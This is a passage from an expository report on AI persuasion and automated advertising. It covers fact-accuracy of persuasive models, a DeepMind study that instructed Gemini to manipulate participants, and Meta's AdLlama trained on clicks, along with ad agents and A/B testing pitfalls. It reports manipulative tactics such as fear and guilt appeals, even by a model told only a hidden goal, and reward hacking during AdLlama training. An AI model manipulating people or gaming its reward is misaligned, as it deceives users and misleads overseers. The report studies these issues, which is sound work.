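Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of the persuaders' 466,769 factual claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower the share of their claims that were accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a share 12.5 percentage points lower than the less persuasive August 2024 version. Telling the newer version to give information reduced its share from 78% to 62%. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

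The evidence suggests that a model trying to make as many claims as possible makes false ones because it runs out of solid ones, rather than because false claims persuade people better. When the largest Llama model was told to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The fabrication test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

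If false claims are a by-product of making a model more persuasive, a company could end up with a misleading model without intending to. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective model, training, instructions and personal information would move opinions by 15.9 percentage points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations would contain 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation.

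A model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making the models less persuasive. A developer that rewarded accuracy as well as persuasion might therefore avoid much of the loss of accuracy, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not try this.

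### Why an average across studies shows no AI advantage

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The combined estimate was 0.02 in favour of the models, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show an overall difference.

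This result is consistent with the *Science* study, which compared persuasive conversations with neutral ones and had no human persuaders. If an AI and a human each move opinions by 8 pp, a study comparing the AI with the human would find a difference of zero, while a study comparing the AI with a neutral conversation would find an effect of 8 pp. The result does look inconsistent with AI's clear lead over debaters and canvassers, but the studies behind the average were very different from that contest.

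The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 results came from older models, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 came from single messages rather than conversations. The *Science* study compared the two formats using the same model for both. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points (pp), and a conversation moved them by 2.9 pp more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 pp and the conversation added 3.6 pp. A single message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. After a month, however, the remaining effect was 3.0 pp for the message and 3.2 pp for the conversation, so the conversation's advantage had almost disappeared.

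The human persuasion that models were compared with also varied. Nearly half of the participants came from two experiments by Chen and colleagues that compared a chatbot with real, professionally made campaign ads. Hölbling and colleagues also included the quiz experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet competed against ordinary participants working for a bonus. The result against campaign ads has changed with later models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that models released in late 2025 outperformed the ads.

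Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between their results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use of AI. When they used model, format and subject together to explain the variation, they found a large advantage for conversation over single messages. But this analysis estimated six quantities from 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise. It also implied that GPT-3 models persuade better than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. The *Science* study is much better evidence that conversation helps, because it used random assignment.

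The single-message results are more relevant to an ordinary text ad than the live-chat results. They give no reason to assume that AI outperforms a professional copywriter by as much as it outperforms a debater in a live chat.

### Telling a model to manipulate

The experiments described above measured how much models changed opinions, and sometimes whether their claims were true. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, also counted manipulative tactics. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements.

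One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to invent information or deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI. Afterwards, participants could use part of a small bonus to donate to a campaign, invest in their chosen fund or pay for a trial of their chosen supplement. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, which participants learned only at the end.

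| Outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched to the promoted fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Policy: switched to the promoted side | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: donated bonus money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Health: switched to the promoted supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

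The switching percentages cover only people who had first preferred the other option. In finance, both versions of the AI clearly beat the cards on both outcomes. On policy, both changed more minds and gained more petition signatures than the cards, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the AI instructed to manipulate changed more minds than the cards, and neither version sold significantly more trials.

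King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's summary of the research, says the AI was least effective on health. That ranking depends partly on subtracting the effect of the cards. The health cards looked like reviews by other users and changed more minds than the cards in the other two domains. Without the subtraction, the AI told to manipulate changed more minds on health than on policy. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information supplied. In the supplement trial, the part of the study closest to an ordinary purchase, a few short customer reviews sold about as many supplements as an AI conversation did.

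Results in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on health and policy, even though the AI and the cards strengthened their existing views less often. As in the petition experiments, changes in opinion poorly predicted what people would do.

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. They found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the AI given only a goal. The AI told to manipulate was not significantly better at changing opinions or getting signatures or donations.

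People changed their views less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The counts are also uncertain, because the model that did the counting matched human judgements only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples.

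Manipulation may still work. In conversations about health, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of people who switched, from 41% to 55%. The researchers did not count manipulative tactics in those conversations, so they could not tell whether the tactics caused the increase. The instruction may also have helped in other ways, since participants rated that version of the model as more knowledgeable.

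When given only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive, Gemini 3 Pro still used at least one of the tactics in about one reply in eleven. This lower rate may be more relevant to advertising, where a company is more likely to give a model a sales target than to order it to manipulate customers.

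## Meta's ad-writing model and its automated campaigns

Meta gets feedback on advertising text as a by-product of running Facebook, because it records whether people click on each ad they are shown. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, had to recruit people to talk to chatbots and then ask them what they thought in order to build a reward model for political conversations. By early 2024, Meta had used its click records to train AdLlama, a language model that writes ads. AdLlama is small and raised clicks only modestly, but Meta tested it on its own platform, with businesses that were paying for real campaigns. It is also part of a larger system in which Meta's software produces ads, selects who sees them and counts the results.

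### Pairs of ads that differ only in their text

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, describe AdLlama in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The model works inside Text Generation, a feature of Ads Manager, Meta's software for setting up ad campaigns. An advertiser types in an ad, and the model suggests other versions, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. Up to five versions can run at once, and Meta's delivery system favours those that perform best.

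When Text Generation launched in November 2023, its model had learned only by imitating examples. Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat, an openly available language model with 7 billion parameters, on ads that a larger model had rewritten following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". A later version also learned from examples by paid human writers. Neither version learned from whether people clicked on the ads. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could use that information. *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* had already described the method's use for ads on Microsoft's search engine Bing.

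An ad's click-through rate depends on its picture, audience and product as well as its words. Restaurants and estate agents attract very different numbers of clicks, so a model trained on raw rates might mostly learn which industries do well. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by using records from an older tool that let advertisers try several human-written texts in the same ad, with the same picture, title and targeting settings. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, paired versions of the same ad, and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. This gave them about 7 million pairs.

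They then trained a reward model to score texts so that winners scored higher than losers. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(text 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two texts, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give each text a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the actual winners as probable as possible. The error for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the actual winner. The error is 0.22 if that probability was 80% and 1.61 if it was 20%.

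Jiang and colleagues also tried training a model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better than it looks, because chance affects which text gets more clicks. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and Facebook shows each one 2,000 times. They should get about 62 and 66 clicks, but chance alone would typically move the gap by about 11. The better text would finish ahead less than two times in three, so even a perfect judge of wording would often appear wrong.

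However, the pairs may not isolate the effect of wording as cleanly as Jiang and colleagues suggest. Meta's tool was optimising delivery while it collected the data, and an ad's text can affect who sees it, so some texts may have won because the system showed them to people who click a lot.

### Rewarding the writer

Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished replies without changing the model that wrote them, whereas Jiang and colleagues used theirs to train the language model that writes the ads. This language model rewrites an ad, the reward model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much the language model can change in one step.

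The practice material was a set of about 5.5 million human-written texts. For each original ad x, the model writes a new text y, and training tries to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

r(x, y) − β × KL(new model, reference model) − α × length(y)

The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score. The other two are penalties, and the constants β and α set how much each one counts.

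KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence and measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, normally the version that training started from. For a given ad, it is the average of the following expression over the texts that the new model writes:

ln(probability of the text under the new model / its probability under the reference model)

If the two models behave identically, the divergence is zero. A text that the new model is 20 times as likely to write as the old one contributes ln 20, or about 3. The penalty helps preserve what the model had already learned about writing sensible ads, which a score based only on clicks might not protect.

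Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long. The penalty counts tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces.

Suppose β is 0.1 and α is 0.005. A 40-token text scores 1.0, and the new model is twice as likely to write it as the reference model. Its total is 1.0 − 0.07 − 0.20 = 0.73. A 100-token text scores 1.3, but the new model is 20 times as likely to write it as the reference model. Its total is 1.3 − 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.50. Training would favour the shorter, more ordinary text even though the reward model predicts fewer clicks for it.

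Even with the penalties, the texts became repetitive or irrelevant after a certain point in training, while their scores kept rising. The language model was exploiting flaws in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. The researchers used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose a version from before the decline.

The training objective doesn't measure whether an ad is true. If a false promise of free delivery attracts clicks, the reward model can learn to score such promises highly, and neither penalty is designed to prevent this. It takes other experiments to show whether training for likes and sales makes models deceptive in practice. In Meta's product, the safeguard that Jiang and colleagues describe is that advertisers must select each text before users see it.

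### Twenty-one more clicks per 10,000 views

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta ran a randomised test with 34,849 US advertisers. Text Generation used AdLlama for 17,217 of them and the improved imitation model for the other 17,632. Both models came from the same small Llama 2 model, so the main difference was the training on clicks. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad versions. Jiang and colleagues measured clicks and views in Facebook's mobile feed, and only for ads that ask for an immediate response, such as a purchase, a sign-up or an app installation.

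Advertisers who had AdLlama got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those without it (p = 0.0296). If AdLlama had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. From the baseline of 3.1%, the increase is from 310 clicks per 10,000 views to about 331. The size of the gain is uncertain, as the published standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, or 2 to 41 extra clicks. Before adjustment for the advertisers' earlier results and other characteristics, the rates were 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% without it, a larger gap than 6.7%.

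Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, an average of 19.9 each instead of 16.8, although they did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But more versions give the delivery system more to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from that choice rather than from better text on average.

The test could also have understated AdLlama's effect because advertisers did not have to use its suggestions. Only about a quarter of them had created an ad with AI-written text in the months before the test. If many also ignored the tool during the test, the gain for those who used it was larger than 6.7%. Both groups had an AI writer, so the result does not show whether AdLlama beats a human copywriter. Independent tests of AI-made ads are better evidence on that question.

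Jiang and colleagues call the click-through rate a proxy for what advertisers want, usually purchases. They used clicks because purchases are too rare to give reliable comparisons. If one click in 20 leads to a purchase, AdLlama's 21 extra clicks per 10,000 views would produce about one extra purchase, provided the extra people who clicked were as likely to buy as the rest. They might be less likely, since an ad's text can attract curious people who don't intend to buy.

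The published results also don't cover whether AdLlama's claims were accurate, whether buyers were happy with what they bought, or how the ads affected people who scrolled past. The researchers mention a possible conflict between performance and creativity, and the need to keep the ads on the platform varied. The test is good evidence that training on clicks produces more clicks, but much weaker evidence of persuasion.

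### What an advertiser still supplies

AdLlama changed only the text of an ad. Meta's automated campaign settings, called Advantage+, cover most other parts of a campaign. According to PPC Land, an advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and a set of pictures, videos and texts. Meta's software determines who sees which version, where it appears and at what price.

A campaign counts as fully automated when the advertiser leaves three things to Meta:

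| Setting | What Meta's software controls | What the advertiser can still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | How money moves between parts of the campaign | The total, and a cost or bid limit |
| Audience | Who sees the ad | Location and minimum age |
| Placement | Where on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, Threads and partner apps the ad runs | Exclusions for the whole account |

Taking back control of any one of them removes the campaign from the automated category. Excluding a single placement from the campaign is enough.

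Meta's automated campaigns were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of roughly $20 billion at the end of 2024, $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and more than $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta figures reported by PPC Land. The latest figure is a little under a third of Meta's annualized advertising revenue for that quarter. It does not show how many advertisers deliberately chose automation, because since May 2025 a campaign has counted as automated if it uses certain settings, some of which are defaults.

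### Larger models for choosing ads

Meta has also enlarged the models that match ads to people. A retrieval system called Andromeda narrows tens of millions of possible ads to a few thousand, and ranking models then estimate how each user will respond to those. *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), a post by Meta engineers, says this ranking has to finish within milliseconds.

The most important ranking model is GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, which does not write ads despite its name. Meta (2025) describes it as a foundation model, a large general model whose learning Meta passes on to its other ad models. GEM works partly from sequences of user behaviour. Knowing that someone looked at tents, then boots, then camping stoves gives a better clue to what they might buy next than knowing only that they clicked on three ads last week.

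Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that the computation used to train GEM grew fourfold in 12 months, and that training now uses several thousand of the newest specialised chips. Another system, the Adaptive Ranking Model, lets Meta run models with around a trillion parameters while people scroll, compared with AdLlama's 7 billion.

The gains below are all Meta's own figures.

| Change | Gain reported by Meta |
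|---|---|
| Andromeda, at launch in December 2024 | 8% higher ad quality |
| GEM, second quarter of 2025 | About 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% more in Facebook's feed |
| Adaptive Ranking Model, on Instagram since late 2025 | 3% more conversions and a 5% higher click-through rate among targeted users |

A difference of a few per cent is worth a lot of money at Meta's scale. The GEM figures come from BestMediaInfo's *Inside GEM, Meta’s ads foundation model that boosts conversions*, and those for the Adaptive Ranking Model come from Meta (2026).

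A ranking model can raise conversions just by finding likelier buyers, so none of these gains required a more persuasive ad. If the number of ads shown stayed the same, the Adaptive Ranking Model's 5% rise in clicks and 3% rise in conversions mean that each click became about 2% less likely to end in a conversion.

### From writing text to running the campaign

In June 2026, at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, Meta presented tools that connect ad writing to ad results. The main one shows advertisers which ads are doing well and why, uses this to generate new ones, and helps to test them. Meta described this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). It offered this tool to selected advertisers first. A feature called brand memory learns a company's style from its existing ads so that new ones resemble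 them.

PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (2026) describes further changes. Text generation now also covers words inside images, and it uses past results to suggest different selling points. Meta added 11 languages to its translation of spoken audio in video ads. It also planned to feed each product's title, price, description and availability into its sales campaigns, and have its software assemble in real time the version of an ad likely to perform best for each viewer. In July it added an image generator, Muse Image, which Hutchinson (2026) covers in *Meta improves AI image generation tools for advertisers*.

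Meta says more than 8 million advertisers use its generative tools for making ads, twice as many as about four months earlier. The count includes anyone who uses the tools, so it does not show how many ads AI produced from start to finish.

Meta then let AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with software, run campaigns. Since July, developers have been able to connect their own AI applications to Meta's ad system through a standard interface. Levitan and Patel (2026) explain in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* that an outside agent can create, edit and delete campaigns, build audiences, read results and set up conversion lift studies, which are Meta's tests of incremental effects.

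Meta followed this in October with new agent functions in Ads Manager. Its business assistant, a chatbot for advertisers, began storing information about what a company tried in the previous quarter, its busy seasons and its stated goals, according to Hutchinson's *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week* (2026). Meio & Mensagem's *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026) reports that advertisers can build campaigns through conversation and describe an audience in ordinary language. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) adds that a new studio can make several versions of one video by changing its length, sound, captions or ending.

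Meta's software can also chat with people after they see an ad. Meta Business Agent, which launched in June 2026, answers customers on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, recommends products and completes sales. Meta says more than a million businesses use it. The Turkish retailer Trendyol reported over 15,000 shopping conversations in its first week with the agent in Saudi Arabia, a figure that doesn't show how many led to sales. This matters because the strongest evidence for AI persuasion comes from live chat, where the AI can respond to objections.

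### How results shape the next ad

Suppose the owner of a candle business has $50 a day to spend on ads. The assistant drafts a campaign, Text Generation suggests several texts, and the owner selects five. Meta's software shows them to different people and shows the ones that do well more often. After a week, a text about gifts has led to the most purchases. The creative tool suggests three more texts about gifts, the owner accepts them, and the process repeats.

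This loop can change the wording of ads without anyone retraining a language model, because successful versions stay in use and become the pattern for new ones. Retraining would add a slower loop that covers many advertisers at once. AdLlama had only one round of training, on old ads by human writers. Jiang and colleagues propose feeding the results of AI-written ads back into the training so that the model could follow trends and try styles absent from the old ads. In the conference talk *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text using Reinforcement Learning*, Nikulkov recommends the method especially for companies that have their own data on results, and few companies have as much of this data as Meta.

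Both loops can favor a text that isn't better. The gift text may have won because it was better, or because the system happened to show it to people shopping for presents. Either way, the candle maker would end up with more and more ads about gifts. Early bad luck can also have a lasting effect, because a text that starts badly gets fewer views and so fewer chances to recover. AdLlama's training data left out any text with fewer than 2,000 views, which would include many the system had dropped early.

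People still approve some of the steps:

| Step | Human decision in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Setting up the campaign | The advertiser sets the objective and budget, though an agent can enter them |
| Writing the text | In the process that Jiang and colleagues describe, the advertiser selects each version |
| Altering pictures | Depends on the settings, some of which Meta has switched on itself |
| Selecting viewers and prices | No approval for individual showings |
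| Changing a running campaign | An outside agent may need approval, if the advertiser has set that rule |

In June 2026, the outdoor retailer REI discovered that an ad with a distorted bicycle had run on Instagram for about a week without its approval. Meta had automatically enrolled REI in a tool that modifies images. By June, Meta was testing a workflow that lets an advertiser's team review changes to its ads before they run.

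Advertisers can limit an outside agent to reading results, or let it make changes only with approval. Levitan and Patel suggest starting with such limits and loosening them as confidence grows. That is sensible advice for one account, but if many advertisers follow it, human approval could gradually disappear across the system without anyone deciding to remove it. An agency can now change the rules for many accounts at once.

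### Cheaper ads for small firms

Automation may help a bakery with two employees more than a large company, which can hire copywriters, designers and full-time ad budget managers. Meta's long-term plan was for a business to supply only a picture of its product and a budget, according to Keegan's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*. Jiang and colleagues argue that better AI-written text lowers the barrier for small and inexperienced advertisers.

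If 10,000 views cost $100, an increase from 310 to 331 clicks due to the ad text alone lowers the cost per click from about 32 cents to about 30 cents. Almost half of the advertisers in the AdLlama test were in the lowest budget category, so the result is relevant to small firms, though the 6.7% increase is an average for advertisers of all sizes. Meta says its business assistant has lowered the cost per result by 12% for the small businesses using it, according to eMarketer's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers*.

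These savings may shrink as the tools spread. An advertiser with better text than its competitors wins more auctions. When everyone's text improves, the number of advertising slots stays roughly the same and advertisers can afford to bid more for each one, so some of the benefit passes to Meta. The AdLlama test could not measure the effect of everyone's text improving, because only half of the advertisers in it had the better model.

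Better matching could also benefit users. Someone with an unusual shoe size would probably prefer an ad for a specialist shop to one for a shop that has nothing in their size. The specialist may be too small to advertise on television, and its customers may be too scattered for an ad in a local newspaper to reach many of them. A system that finds those customers helps them and the shop without needing to change what anyone wants.

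Meta's broadest evidence is a study of more than a million campaigns in April 2026. Meta estimated that each dollar of advertising produced $4.13 in sales, 25% more than in 2022. According to PPC Land, the study followed a method by academic economists that uses randomised experiments to estimate the sales that ads caused. This is much more informative than counting purchases after clicks. But the $4.13 is revenue, not profit, so an advertiser that keeps less than about 24 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods would lose money at that rate. The average also doesn't show which campaigns did badly, and Meta has an interest in the result because it sells the ads.

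### Complaints about control and measurement

Meta has gradually reduced advertisers' control over who sees their ads and where the ads appear. In January 2025 it removed the option to exclude people by detailed interests, saying that campaigns performed 22% better without it. In October 2025 it introduced a default that lets up to 5% of a budget go to each placement the advertiser has excluded. In August 2026 some advertisers reported that the control over placements was disappearing. Its replacement lets them lower their bid for a placement by at most 90%, so a $10 bid becomes $1 and the ad can still appear there. A company that wants to keep its name away from certain content may care more about excluding a placement completely than about a lower average cost.

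Digiday reports that marketers still complain that Advantage+ is a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but not how it works. This makes faults hard to diagnose, such as the one on 23 April 2024, when thousands of accounts used up their daily budgets within hours. Others object to the ads themselves. The consultant Tom Goodwin coined "average-vertising" for competent ads that nobody remembers, a weakness that would not show up in a test of immediate clicks.

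The dispute over measurement is more serious, because the loop depends on measurement. In one test, automated campaigns caused only 17% of the conversions credited to them. If that is typical, the system is learning mostly from people who would have bought anyway, and it may rate the ads shown to them as the best. PPC Land also reports that systems optimised for clicks tend to shift towards older users, who click more, whatever audience the advertiser asked for.

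Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, alleged in an August 2025 complaint that Meta had overstated the return on one type of ad by 17% to 19% by counting shipping fees and taxes as revenue. Meta had not publicly resolved the allegations by September 2026. Such an error might not change which of two similar ads appears to perform better, since it would inflate the returns of both. But it could lead an advertiser to move money to that type of ad from other types or other platforms.

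Lift studies are the best remedy Meta offers, and outside agents can now set them up. An agent that checked incremental sales before expanding a campaign could correct some of these mistakes, but the advertiser would have to give it that goal and accept slower answers. Small firms have the most to gain from automated advertising, yet a firm with a few dozen sales a month would rarely have enough data to tell a real effect from chance.

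## AI-made ads in live campaigns

AdLlama's 6.7% gain in clicks was relative to another AI writer. Other researchers have compared AI-made ads with human-made ones in live campaigns, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the AI made, whose work it competed with and what the researchers counted.

### One travel article, four audiences

El Fraihi and colleagues tested whether language models can improve ads by tailoring them to a demographic group. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama 3.1 model write Facebook ads for 20 articles in the Guardian, a British newspaper. The models wrote for women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 and adults aged 55 or over, and personalised the text in three ways:

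- Linguistic personalisation changes the tone or addresses the group directly.
- Conceptual personalisation adds themes that the article lacks, such as nostalgia for older readers.
- Contextual personalisation picks out parts of the article likely to interest the group. For a hiking article, that might be endurance for men and scenery for women.

The models produced 780 ads, including 60 for a general audience. GPT-4o scored them all, and the researchers ran the best ads for one travel article in the UK. Each group's campaign compared five versions with the same picture. Meta's A/B testing tool divided the audience and showed each part one version, on a budget of €20 a day for three days. The table shows the share of people reached who liked, commented on, shared or saved the ad.

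| Version | Women | Men | Aged 18–24 | Aged 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture without text | 26% | 21% | 24% | 13% |
| General text | 21% | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| Linguistic | 27% | 20% | 26% | 14% |
| Conceptual | 26% | 24% | 22% | 20% |
| Contextual | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |

Overall, neither the general text nor any kind of personalisation significantly raised engagement compared with the picture alone. Linguistic personalisation worked significantly worse for older adults than for younger ones. In the older adults' campaign, 14% engaged with the linguistically personalised text, compared with 19% for the general text.

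The test was too small to detect modest effects. Each version reached about 480 to 820 people. With 600 people per version and engagement near 22%, two equally good ads could easily differ by almost 5 percentage points by chance. A relative gain as large as AdLlama's would be about 1.5 points here. The models date from 2024 and the ads promoted an article, so the results may not apply to newer models or to product ads.

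Still, the result fits the small effect of personalisation in political conversations. In *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, Zaino describes contrary evidence from a study of 21,000 consumers. Personalised AI-made videos drew more clicks than generic videos or still images, although the researchers list novelty among the questions that need more study.

El Fraihi and colleagues also asked 200 people from each group which text they preferred, but the answers were a poor guide to how people responded in the live campaigns. Men, women and young adults most often chose the general text, yet it had the lowest engagement of the five versions among women and young adults. Older adults expected the linguistic version to appeal most to people like them, but it did worst in their campaign.

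### Wording that changes the audience

Personalised text had a clearer effect on who saw the ad. In a separate experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues let Meta show the ads to anyone in the UK. They ran 30 copies of each ad for 12 hours and compared who saw them with who saw the picture alone.

When the ads had no text, 63% of the people they reached were men. Linguistic personalisation for women lowered men's share by just over 8 percentage points, to 54%. Contextual personalisation for young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%. An advertiser could therefore skew an ad's audience towards one sex or age group without changing its audience settings, perhaps by accident.

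The method failed for older adults. They made up 14% of the audience when the ad used the picture alone, but adding text with linguistic and conceptual personalisation for them cut their share to about 8%. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that Meta's system did not associate the article with older people, and that the added text made the ad seem even less relevant.

### Why a platform's A/B test is not a true experiment

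Live comparisons are hard to interpret because Meta's delivery software determines who sees each version, even in an A/B test. The versions can therefore reach different kinds of people, which researchers call divergent delivery.

In an invented example, a shop tests two ads for walking boots:

| | Clicks among younger people | Clicks among older people | Audience reached | Overall click-through rate |
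|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 4.0% | 2.0% | 80% younger | 3.6% |
| Ad B | 4.4% | 2.2% | 30% younger | 2.9% |

Suppose ad B gets a higher click rate than ad A among both younger and older people. Ad A can still win the test if the ad platform's software shows it mostly to younger people, who click more. Comparing results by age would correct this error, but in a real campaign the audiences can also differ in ways the advertiser cannot see, as Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*.

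Burtch, Moakler and colleagues measured how common the problem is in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025). Four of the five researchers work for Meta, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack. Across 181,890 A/B tests, they compared audiences on age, sex and other characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to summarise each user's interests and behaviour. They found a statistically significant difference in 25% of these comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce about 5%.

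Burtch and colleagues argue that Meta designed the tool this way on purpose. An advertiser usually wants to know which ad will do better under normal delivery, and the test measures this. It does not show which message is more persuasive to the same people. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 published studies for *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* and found that most had wrongly presented such tests as randomised experiments.

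Careful settings can reduce the problem. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of it in tests where every version had the same objective, audience, budget, bidding and placement, but they could find only 20 such tests by advertisers. Another approach is to buy enough advertising to reach nearly everyone in the chosen audience, which leaves the software little choice over who sees the ads. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) used this approach in an experiment on the comments under ads. El Fraihi and colleagues kept budgets, schedules and bidding the same, but they do not treat their engagement results as the effect of wording alone.

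### Personality-matched ads

Divergent delivery also casts doubt on a well-known study from before language models could write ads. In 2017, Matz and colleagues reported that matching Facebook ads to people's psychological traits substantially changed their behaviour. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's software could have chosen different users for each ad as it learned who responded, so a matched ad might have done better because it reached people who were more likely to buy. The experiments therefore could not separate the effect of personality matching from the effect of Facebook's choice of audience, though matching may still work.

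Language models have lowered the cost of matching ads to people's personalities. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared ads written for 400 participants' personalities by a language model and by human experts. Participants preferred the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In a second study, with 800 people, the ads used general persuasive principles such as authority and scarcity, and participants chose the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. Both studies measured preferences in a survey, so they are weak evidence about live campaigns.

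### Matched ads on Taboola

Taboola places ads on news sites such as NBC News and USA Today. In July 2023 it released GenAI Ad Maker, which creates ad images and captions. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) examines how the images performed, using records that Taboola supplied. Taboola offers the tool free to its advertisers, so it has a commercial interest in the findings.

In the raw data, ads with AI-generated images had a click-through rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for ads with human-made images. But advertisers chose when to use the AI tool. If they used it mostly in campaigns that attract many clicks anyway, this comparison would overstate the effect of AI images on clicks.

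Exner and colleagues compared ads that the same advertiser had created on the same day, for the same campaign and product. This left 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers. They counted results for each set only until its first ad ended, because advertisers tend to keep successful ads running longer.

In this stricter comparison, the advantage disappeared. AI images got an estimated 4% or so fewer clicks, with a 95% interval from roughly 13% fewer to 6% more. Taboola's software could still have chosen different viewers for each ad, though Exner and colleagues think this matters less than on Meta because Taboola knows less about its users.

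Online workers then judged whether each image looked AI-made. They thought 47% of the AI images were probably or definitely made by humans.

| Click-through rate in the raw data | Did not look AI-made | Looked AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made image | 0.67% | 0.55% |

The pattern held in the stricter comparison. Among images that looked definitely human-made, the AI-generated ones drew about a third more clicks than the human-made ones. This lead shrank and then reversed as images looked more artificial.

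Human-made images that looked artificial also got fewer clicks, so people may dislike some of the features that make an image look artificial, rather than AI itself. Strong colours, for example, made images look AI-made, while faces made them look human-made.

PPC Land (2026), reporting on Taboola's announcement of the research, dates the data to 2025. But the paper, which reports the same click-through rates, used ads from June to August 2023, so the images came from Stable Diffusion 2, a model that is now very old. In a later presentation of *AI in disguise*, Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) report that images from newer models still vary in how artificial they look.

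### Complete AI ads and the cost of a label

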